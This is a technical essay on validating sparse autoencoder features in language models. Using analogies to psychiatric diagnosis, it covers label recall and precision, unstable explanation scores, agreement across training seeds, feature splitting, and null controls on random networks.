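The explainer writes the label to fit the top examples, so a good fit to those examples is not evidence that the label is correct. Testing the label on new passages is better, but not if researchers again choose those on which the latent fires most strongly. Similarly, a psychiatrist might describe depression from the most severely ill patients in one hospital, then check the description on the most severely ill patients in another. This would not show whether the description fits mild cases or people who never came to hospital.

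Paulo and colleagues found this problem in practice. Explanations based on top examples were concise and specific, but they did poorly on passages where the latent fired weakly. Explanations based on examples of all strengths covered more of the latent's activity, though some were too broad to mean much. Scoring the explanations only on the strongest examples would have hidden this difference. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, similarly argues that most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent has nothing to do with the bridge.

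Adding a few random passages to the test hardly helps. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron with the label "the years 2000 and 2001" that really fires only on "2000". The five top passages all contain "2000", so the label fits them. A passage containing "2001" would expose the error, but if a fraction $q$ of all passages contain it, the chance that at least one of five random passages does is

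$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q .$$

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test misses the error 99.5 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues then sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, a neuron fired 64 percent of the time on text that fitted its label. Only 50 percent of the text that activated the neurons fitted their labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this group, neurons with higher simulation scores did not have more accurate labels. The weakness in the scoring method also applies to SAEs, but these error rates may not, because neurons tend to be more polysemantic than SAE latents.

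Testing a label only on random passages would be worse. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) consider a latent that fires on about one token in 10,000, when the text mentions Socrates or Los Angeles. A random test set would probably contain neither, so it could not test any label for that latent.

### A poor latent with perfect top examples

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 passages about brain science. A latent labeled "brain science" fires on 300 of them and on 100 passages about other things. Its precision, the share of its activations that fit the label, is 300/400, or 75 percent. Its recall, the share of brain science passages on which it fires, is 300/1,000, or 30 percent.

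If the 100 mistakes are among the weakest activations, the top 20 examples will all be about brain science. A random sample of 20 activations would include about five mistakes, but no sample of activations would include any of the 700 passages that the latent missed. A test with five top passages and five drawn at random from all 100,000 would probably find neither problem. The latent is wrong on only 800 passages, so about 96 percent of such tests would contain no errors.

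The mix of passages in the test also affects precision. The latent fires on only about one in 1,000 of the passages that are not about brain science, but there are 99,000 such passages, so it produces about 99 false positives. If half the test passages were about brain science, its precision would be above 99 percent. Researchers therefore need to measure precision on activations from ordinary text, or correct for the mix.

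Interpretability papers often call recall "sensitivity" and precision "specificity". The second term can confuse readers with a medical background, because in medicine specificity is the share of people without a disease who test negative. This latent's specificity would be 99.9 percent by the medical definition.

### Measuring sensitivity

To measure recall, researchers have to find passages by their content, without looking at the latent's activity. Turner, Jermyn and Batson did this in 2024 for some of the latents that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted. As they report in an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant each concept was to 160,000 short passages. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions failed to fire on most passages where the concept was present, including some with the highest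 ratings. For example, the brain science latent did not fire anywhere in a passage about scar tissue blocking the growth of nerve fibres.

The missed text could reflect a problem with the label or with the latent. Turner and colleagues found other latents active on some of it, including one that fires close to the word "brain", so several latents may together cover the topic. A more specific latent may also fire in place of a general one on some text, which is called feature absorption. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapts existing scoring methods to work without a written explanation, so that a latent's quality can be assessed separately from its label's.

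Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took the same approach to sensitivity. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activated it, including its ten strongest. GPT-4.1-mini read these and, without seeing any label, wrote ten new passages with the same property. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

They sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million latents in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. After removing rare latents and those that often stopped firing when passages were shortened, they had 2,061 left. Most did well, but of the 1,347 with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

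Bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini could have caused these failures. To check, annotators compared 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a latent with real examples for that latent. They also rated control passages that had activated the latent, without knowing which passages were controls. They rated 79 percent of the failures and 83 percent of the controls indistinguishable from the real examples. Only one failure seemed unrelated.

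Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven SAE designs.

These averages look inconsistent with the silent latents at Anthropic partly because the two studies tested different ranges of text. Passages modelled on a latent's top examples stay close to those examples, whereas passages that Claude rated as relevant to brain science could come from anywhere in the field. A latent can be reliable near its top examples and still cover little of the concept in its label. Filtering probably also raised the averages, because it removed 79 percent of the latents in the million-latent SAEs and left those that were more common and probably simpler.

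A narrower label sometimes solves the problem. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts latents and their labels. One latent had a label about web development instructions. Passages written to fit this label did not activate it at all, but passages about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. Another latent was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

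### Scores that do not depend on the explanation

A high score, even on new passages, does not guarantee that the explanation is good. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that simulation relies on a second opaque model, and that model's own ability to match patterns may produce the score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that simple rules can score well without any explanation.

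Chen studied fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for GPT-2 small. Passages where the latent did not fire had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, while those where it fired had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in passages where the latent did not fire, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) of 96.9 percent. Language models that read the explanations reached 83.8 percent. On a fresh sample of latents, another rule reached 90.2 percent without being given the number of marks, while the models reached 84.4 percent.

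Chen did not find that these shortcuts had made published comparisons wrong. When he removed the differences in marking, one model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored almost the same. But if a rule that ignores the explanation can score 97 percent, a score of 84 percent is weak evidence that the explanation is right. A better test also gives the scoring model another latent's explanation and compares the results. This comparison gave evidence for the explanations. On passages cut at random positions, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the right explanation and at 0.013 when it had the wrong one.

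Scores for individual latents are also unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored the same latents after changing the text collection, the random choice of examples, the explaining model or the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the SAE did. With simulation and detection, the ten best latents from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as they would by chance. Average scores changed much less, so they did not reveal this instability. A "deception" latent picked for its high score on one draw may therefore have scored well by chance.

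### Two ways to read a description

Even if the measurements are sound and a latent's recall really is 30 percent, what this implies depends on how the researcher reads the label. Kendler distinguishes constitutive diagnostic criteria, where meeting the criteria is all there is to having the disorder, from indicative criteria, which are fallible signs of a condition that exists apart from the list. He considers the DSM's criteria indicative and thinks psychiatrists make a mistake when they treat them as the disorder itself. For example, many depressed patients have anxiety, which is not among the DSM's nine symptoms of major depression. If the criteria are indicative, anxiety could be as much a part of the illness as poor sleep, which is listed.

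On a constitutive reading, a "brain science feature" is whatever fires on text about brain science. By that definition, a latent that fails to fire on 70 percent of such text is a bad match, whatever further experiments show. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to detect a particular kind of text.

On an indicative reading, the label is a rough guide to some property the model uses, and the latent's activity is an imperfect sign of that property. The 700 passages where the latent was inactive could mean that the property is narrower than the label, perhaps limited to academic writing about the brain. They could also mean that the SAE fails to detect the property in some contexts, or that several latents share it. More text can help test the first possibility, but testing the other two requires evidence about the rest of the dictionary and the model's computation.

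The indicative reading fits the idea of features as property clusters, which have no strict definition. It also makes it easy for a researcher to dismiss as atypical any passage that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. The best protection is to decide before testing which results would count against the label.

### Writing the test before running it

The following procedure combines the lessons of these studies. Its numbers are only examples, since an alarm for dangerous requests needs higher recall than a latent used to explore a dataset.

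1. Write the description after reading activations of all strengths. Make it precise enough for someone else to sort passages by it. "Reports of experiments on the brain" is better than "brain science". Note whether it is meant as a definition or as a guide to something in the model.
2. List the near misses, which are passages that resemble the description but don't fit it, such as a brain teaser, a report of an experiment on the liver or a profile of a neurosurgeon. Include closely related topics, because an SAE contains clusters of latents for similar concepts that fire in different contexts, as a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread notes.
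3. Write down the disconfirming result. For example, the label fails if the latent fires on fewer than 70 of 100 new passages that fit it, if fewer than 80 of 100 random activations fit it, or if the latent fires on more than 10 of 100 near misses. It also fails if another latent's label scores as well.
4. Ask someone who did not write the label to choose and judge the passages without seeing the activations, and only then run the model on them.

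With 100 passages, a measured recall of 30 percent has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a result close to the threshold should be checked on more passages. If the label fails, its errors can be used to write a better one. AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), a repost of OpenAI's announcement, reports that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing the neuron's activations on them. The revised label then has to be tested on new passages, because the counterexamples were used to write it.

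## Checking whether the method finds the same feature twice

A label that passes these tests still describes only one latent in one trained SAE, and another training run might not produce that latent. Psychiatrists often disagreed about the same patient's diagnosis, and they needed a way to measure agreement before they could improve it.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is misleading when a condition is rare. Two doctors who each diagnose a disorder in one patient in a hundred, picked at random, will agree about 98 percent of the time, because they agree about nearly everyone who doesn't get the diagnosis. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

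$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the doctors agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each made the diagnosis at the same rate but chose the patients at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The largest American test of this kind preceded DSM-5, the manual's fifth edition. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports on 11 academic centres where two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, using their usual methods and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The trials gave sufficiently precise results for 15 adult diagnoses and eight in children and adolescents. Some of the adult results were:

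| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Range between sites |
|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.19 |

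The DSM-5 trials counted values from 0.40 to 0.59 as "good" and from 0.60 to 0.79 as "very good", and 14 of the 23 results fell in these two bands. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, point out that psychiatrists in the 1970s considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory. The DSM-III trials had reported 0.81 for schizophrenia. Comparing the DSM-5 results with the DSM-III results is not quite fair to DSM-5, because in a third of the DSM-III cases both clinicians rated the same interview, and many diagnoses had fewer than six patients.

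Boberg and colleagues also ran their own test, in which 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnosed written cases. Pairs of doctors agreed about 55 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance, which gives 0.48 on a statistic interpreted like kappa. Psychiatrists did not do significantly better than trainees.

Kappa is hard to judge by intuition. The editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* describes an illness that affects 10 percent of a clinic's patients, and puts kappa at 0.46 when two colleagues agree 85 percent of the time. But if both colleagues diagnose the illness in 10 percent of patients, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. A kappa of 0.46 would require about 90 percent agreement.

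Some of the values in the table are low because many patients met the criteria for several disorders at once, a problem that matters for SAEs too. Suppose one clinician records PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems, while another records only PTSD because they think it accounts for all the symptoms. The two clinicians noticed much the same things in the same patient, but they agree only on the PTSD diagnosis.

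### Reliable criteria that disagree with each other

A set of criteria can have high kappa and still pick out the wrong patients. By the 1970s psychiatrists had several precise definitions of schizophrenia. In one of several studies that applied them all to the same patients, the definitions were about equally reliable, but the broadest produced seven times as many diagnoses as the narrowest.

Suppose the narrowest definition covers 4 percent of patients and the broadest covers 28 percent. Even if everyone who meets the narrow definition also meets the broad one, kappa between the two is only 0.19. Two doctors using the same definition could agree well with each other, whichever definition it was, so reliability gives no reason to prefer one to the other. According to the review *Competing Definitions of Schizophrenia*, experts settled the definitions in DSM-IV and ICD-10 (the World Health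 Organization's classification) by consensus to improve reliability, and the validity of those definitions remains unclear.

SAE designs could have the same problem. Two designs might each produce a nearly identical dictionary on every run, even though one design's dictionary differs from the other's. Retraining either one would not reveal the disagreement.

### Kappa for two latents

Kappa can compare two latents if each token counts as a patient and firing counts as a diagnosis. Suppose two latents each fire on 1 percent of tokens and coincide on half of those. Both fire on 0.5 percent of tokens, and exactly one fires on another 1 percent, so they agree on 99 percent. Chance agreement is $0.01^2 + 0.99^2 = 0.9802$, and therefore

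$$\kappa = \frac{0.99 - 0.9802}{1 - 0.9802} \approx 0.49 .$$

More generally, if each latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and the other also fires on a share $s$ of those, kappa is $(s-p)/(1-p)$. For rare latents, this is almost equal to the overlap $s$. The 99 percent figure mostly reflects how rarely either latent fires.

The useful test is to train a second SAE from a different seed, the random starting point of the training run, and see whether it finds the same features. Rerunning the first SAE tests nothing, because a trained SAE always gives the same output for the same input. In psychiatric terms, training a second SAE is closer to asking a second committee to write a diagnostic manual from the same patients than to asking a second doctor to apply the existing one.

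### Training the same SAE again

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the random seed.

The latents in an SAE have no natural order, so latent 500 in one run doesn't correspond to latent 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They paired the latents once by their encoder directions, which determine when latents fire, and once by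 their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7, meaning an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35 percent of the latents in each of the nine had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

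Many of these orphans had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865, although its cosine similarity with its partner was only 0.10. Latents shared by more runs had higher scores on average, but a latent with a clear label did not always reappear. Each run evidently lacked some interpretable latents that appeared in other runs.

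SAEs can also agree because they started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, which probably helped the latents to match.

Chance matches are a much smaller concern for features than for diagnoses. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one dictionary before comparing it with another. The rotation preserved the angles between that dictionary's features but destroyed any real correspondence with the other, and no pair of features then reached a cosine similarity of 0.7.

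### Which latents come back

*Position* argues that such results are too pessimistic and that researchers should routinely measure consistency and try to improve it. Its experiments on Pythia 160M reached a consistency score of 0.80 for Top-k SAEs with about 16,000 latents. That score is the average cosine between matched decoder directions, so it doesn't mean that 80 percent of latents were shared. For example, if 60 percent of pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.79, but only 60 percent would pass a threshold of 0.7. The experimenters also tuned each design to maximize the score, so 0.80 shows what tuning can achieve.

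The score also ignores the sign of the cosine, so it would count two latents with exactly opposite directions as a perfect match. Latents in a standard SAE never have negative activations, so these two would push the model's state opposite ways.

The two papers reach different results on which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between Top-k SAEs, but in *Position*, Top-k had one of the two highest scores. The papers used different models, settings and measures, any of which could explain the difference. In *Position*, the standard SAE also had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered its average.

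Within a single SAE, the average cosine in *Position* also rose with frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. A single run is therefore least likely to find rare latents reliably, including any for rare but dangerous behaviour. Matched latents with higher cosines tended to have more similar explanations. A language model rated the similarity from 1 to 10, and the average was 1.7 for the pairs with the lowest cosines and 8.3 for those with the highest.

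Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the stability of individual latents. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and, for each latent in one SAE, counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. This is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's, which also required the encoder directions to match. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

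Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to make the comparison fairer because unstable latents fired less often. Explanations of unstable latents were also more than three times as likely to mention substrings, meaning fragments of words.

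The individual directions of unstable latents changed between runs, but they tended to lie in the same region of activation space, so these latents were not simply noise. Suppose one run has three perpendicular latents and another has a latent that points equally between them. Its cosine with each is only 0.58, so it has no match at a threshold of 0.7, yet combining the three latents reproduces its direction exactly. The runs share a subspace, the set of all directions that can be built from those three latents, but divide it differently, like the two clinicians who notice the same symptoms and divide them into different diagnoses.

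Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize unstable latents from their directions in one run, and it worked about as well in another. But by their measure, the region these latents occupy spans about 60 percent of the available dimensions, and any two subspaces that large would overlap somewhat. The region's recurrence is evidence of where some of the model's activity lies, but it doesn't support claims about any particular latent there.

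Lim and colleagues looked for ways to predict a latent's stability without retraining. The best single predictor was crowding, a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more ways to place the directions. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding alone ranked them correctly about 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for frequency alone and 87 percent for a classifier that used six statistics.

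A latent in a crowded region might seem stable only because a neighbour in the other run happened to point in a similar direction. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing activations. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, but the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03, so the matches were not just nearby directions. The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models and, after rescaling, on GPT-2. It could help researchers decide which latents to retest, although a prediction of stability is weaker evidence than a match.

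### Making latents more consistent

More training data keeps making an SAE's latents more stable after reconstruction has mostly stopped improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched latents rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million. Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already only slightly worse than at 500 million. Good reconstruction is therefore little evidence that an SAE's latents are stable.

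Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually find the same features. One condition is that all the best possible solutions contain the same features, and more data cannot make that true.

Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap when they increased the size of the dictionary or the number of active latents. Lim and colleagues found that after a billion tokens, 64 percent of latents were stable when 64 could be active per token, 56 percent when 128 could, and only 3 percent when 256 could. Most latents in the last group hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16 percent were stable.

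An experiment in *Position* trained SAEs with 160 latents on data generated from only 80 known features, so the dictionary was too large. The SAEs recovered the known features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The first score covers only the 80 latents that best fit the known features, while the second covers all 160, including surplus latents that can duplicate a feature in different ways. In this case, the SAEs recovered the true features almost completely despite the mediocre score between runs.

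Researchers have proposed several changes to training to make runs more consistent. *Aligned Training* (2026) fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1, which leaves fewer possible solutions. On Gemma 2 2B, this made two runs more alike throughout training. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had more stable latents. Further training made some latents less stable, which suggests that the discarded directions were useful for reconstruction.

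Pooling has a drawback. Dropping every diagnosis that doctors find difficult could raise a psychiatric manual's average kappa, but doctors would still see patients with those conditions.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* adds that a consistent dictionary does not guarantee consistent activations. For example, two encoders could share the earlier dictionary of three directions spaced 120 degrees apart but activate different latents on the same input. The paper therefore counts an SAE as identifiable only if independent runs give nearly the same directions and activations, apart from order and sign.

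To get closer to this, the paper makes several changes to a Top-k SAE. One allows negative activations, so that a single latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The paper also derives a condition on the dictionary $D$ under which the activations $z$ are nearly unique:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

For small $\delta$, this means that a combination of latents must not largely cancel out. The three-direction dictionary fails badly when all three latents are active with strength 1, because their directions sum to zero. A large dictionary has too many combinations to check, so the paper applies the condition only to those that arise from pairs of activation patterns in the data. The modified SAEs were more stable than standard Top-k SAEs and reconstructed activations better. However, the guarantee depends on the data and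 assumes, among other things, that no two latents always occur together.

### Three ways to call two latents the same

The shares so far come mostly from comparing latents' directions, and even then the rules for counting a match differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the share of latents with any decoder match above 0.7 and the share that also pass an encoder test with the same partner. A researcher could also test whether two latents fire on the same tokens, or whether removing them has the same effect.

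Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define all three kinds of similarity. Let $d_j$ and $d_k$ be the decoder directions of two latents and $z_j$ and $z_k$ their activations. Direction similarity and activation similarity are

$$c = d_j \cdot d_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}},$$

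where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. Unlike kappa, $\rho$ takes account of how strongly the latents fire. Effect similarity compares the changes in the model's output when a researcher removes each latent's contribution, again using a cosine.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have a direction similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse, even when both SAEs reconstruct their data perfectly. For example, a latent that fires on Arabic news and one that fires on Arabic poetry might have the same direction but never fire together. A latent for Arabic and a latent for politics could have perpendicular directions but an activation similarity of 1, if both always fire in the same proportion in the collection being tested.

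A feature's effects depend on its activations, its direction and the rest of the model. If the later layers act as a fixed linear map, effect similarity equals the activation similarity $\rho$ times the cosine between the two features' directions after the map has transformed them, so it cannot exceed $\rho$. Perpendicular directions can still have the same effect, because the later layers may turn both into the same change in the output. Real models are not linear, so this is only an approximation for small changes.

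*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested effects directly in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution, recorded how the output changed, and did the same with the matching latent from another run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed random.

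Before the later layers process the change, the error between two latents' contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. If the strengths are equal, the error stays below 0.25 only when $c\rho$ is at least 0.875. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 has an error of 0.6 even if the two latents fire identically. A pair with 0.9 on both measures also fails, with an error of 0.38. The usual threshold for a shared latent is therefore too loose to show that two latents are interchangeable in an experiment.

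On the first set of test images, predictions based on this error were wrong about the result at the output for at most 1.3 percent of pairs in each setting. A rule based on encoder and decoder directions was wrong for up to 3.4 percent, and it required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96. These thresholds come from vision models, and language models might need different ones. Researchers can screen pairs with the check that needs less compute, then run the full model on the pairs that matter.

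### When one latent becomes two

All three measures can show a loss where there is none. Suppose a latent in one SAE fires with strength $z$ on all Arabic text. Another SAE has two latents with that same direction, one for Arabic news and one for all other Arabic text. Each fires with strength $z$ on its own part, so together they do exactly what the original does.

A latent's energy is its average squared activation. Let $m$ be the energy of the original and $m_1$ the energy of the news latent. The two are active together only on news, where their activations are equal, so the average of their product is $m_1$. Their activation similarity is

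$$\rho = \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{m\, m_1}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_1}{m}} .$$

If each half has equal energy, its similarity to the original is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. With a threshold of 0.8, neither half would count as a match, and the feature would appear to be missing from the second SAE. With three equal parts, the similarity falls to 0.58, which is below even a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching also pairs the original with at most one half, leaving the other unmatched or paired with an unrelated feature.

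Each half would also fail Li's test, because it lacks half of the original's squared contribution, which gives an error of 0.5 before the later layers. Li therefore also tried replacements that combine several latents.

Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for rearranging one distribution into another with the smallest total movement. Each latent starts with a mass equal to its share of its SAE's total energy. The method moves this mass to latents in the other SAE, and moving one unit between two latents adds $2(1-\rho)$ to the total. Unlike one-to-one matching, it can divide one latent's mass among several partners. In the example, it sends half of the Arabic latent's mass to each new latent.

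The total cost can still be misleading, because the cost of moving the mass to either half is about 0.59 per unit even though the two halves together reproduce the original perfectly. The useful evidence is where the mass goes. A researcher can then check whether the combined contribution of the features that receive it matches the original.

In one real comparison, two latents from different runs both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The first sent 98.75 percent of its mass to the second, but this made up only 54.76 percent of the second's mass, and the rest came from elsewhere. A yes-or-no matching rule would miss this asymmetry.

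Rare latents still affect the result when latents are weighted by energy. On larger models, the weakest latents held about 10 percent of the energy but accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the total measured disagreement between runs. The choice of text also affected the result in a very small model trained on children's stories, where the runs disagreed slightly more on stories about families than on stories about animals. Suvorikova and colleagues found no clear difference between texts in three larger models, using ten seeds on each. They caution that two latents matched by transport may not have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

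### What unreliability implies about validity

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* argues that a diagnosis cannot be valid without being reliable. If clinicians can't agree on who has a disorder, there is no reason to expect the patients they diagnose with it to share a cause or respond to the same treatment.

The argument carries over only partly to SAEs. An unreliable diagnosis changes when another doctor sees the patient, but a latent found in only one training run still activates the same way on the same input. Other researchers can download that SAE, repeat an ablation and get the same result. If the latent consistently has the effects its label predicts, its absence from other runs does not cancel that evidence. Those runs may have split the feature, combined it with another or missed it.

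If equally good SAE training runs with different seeds divide the same activity in different ways, at least some of the divisions depend on the seed. This weakens the claim that a latent is one of the model's basic units. It is less damaging to claims about mechanisms or usefulness, because different sets of latents could all draw on the same mechanism, and a detector built on a latent can stay useful as long as its owner keeps the same SAE.

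Agreement across 96 seeds is also weaker evidence than agreement across 96 independent investigations would be. Every run uses the same text and training objective, so all of them may merge the same two features. Agreement also doesn't show whether a network that has learned nothing would yield equally convincing latents.

Claims that a feature is absent need the most caution. If each training run has a 30 percent chance of producing a particular latent, five independent runs will all miss it about 17 percent of the time. A single SAE with no "deception" latent is therefore poor evidence that the model has no such feature.

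## Checking whether the method finds features where there are none

A latent that appears in every training run may still be a product of the method, because the method is the same each time. Researchers can test for this with a null control. They run the whole procedure on something that cannot contain the features and see whether the scores fall. If the scores stay high, they are not evidence for the features.

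A well-known null control used a dead salmon. In 2009 neuroscientists put the fish in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with the standard methods of the time. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested so many small regions that some passed the statistical test by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes similar controls for neural networks. A researcher can randomize all of a network's weights, randomize one block of them, or use a copy from partway through training. Each control rules out a different explanation. For example, if a feature's score stays high after one block is randomized, the feature does not depend on what that block learned. Psychiatrists have no equivalent because they cannot examine an ordinary brain that has never learned anything.

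### Networks with random weights

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of them. One copy had the model's weights from before training. Two others had random numbers with the same mean and variance in place of the trained weights, though one of these kept the trained vectors for individual tokens. In a final control, they fed the trained network new random noise in place of every token, so the same token gave a different input each time it appeared.

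The researchers then had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE and scored its explanations by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the larger models, explanations scored about as well for latents from random networks as for latents from the trained one. Only explanations for the noise control scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained networks about equally well.

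Even a random network gives each token its own fixed vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for a single word. One latent from an untrained network fired on "papers" in passages about abrasive papers, proofreading and vehicle documents. A latent like this is easy to explain, and the explanation predicts its activity well.

Random layers also preserve sparse structure. Suppose the activations entering a layer are a sparse sum of directions, $h = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ holds their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

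$$Wh = (WD)\,z .$$

The directions have changed but their strengths have not, so the output is as sparse a sum as the input. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps might make their inputs look sparser, but they did not establish how much this effect contributes to their main result.

A random network therefore still contains the identity of each word, but nothing that depends on training, such as a concept of deception. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found learned features. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

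### Measures that separate trained networks from random ones

Bricken and colleagues had already run this control on their one-layer model in 2023. The forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* quotes their result. Many latents from the random network responded to single tokens such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. One commenter argues that the average scores are similar because single-token latents are the easiest kind to explain.

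Heap and colleagues measured this difference. For each latent, let $p_t$ be the share of its activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A latent that fires only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose from early layers to later ones, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

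In the largest model, only the trained network had latents that both responded to many different tokens (high entropy) and had good explanations. High entropy alone is not a sign of quality, because the noise control had it too. A researcher can therefore compare how many latents meet both criteria in each network, instead of comparing average scores.

Another measure concerns the network's computation. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE on a network component's input and another on its output, and measures how much each output latent changes when each input latent changes slightly. It also trains the SAEs to keep these dependencies few. Limiting the dependencies worked much better on a trained transformer than on one with random weights, although the paper calls the finding preliminary.

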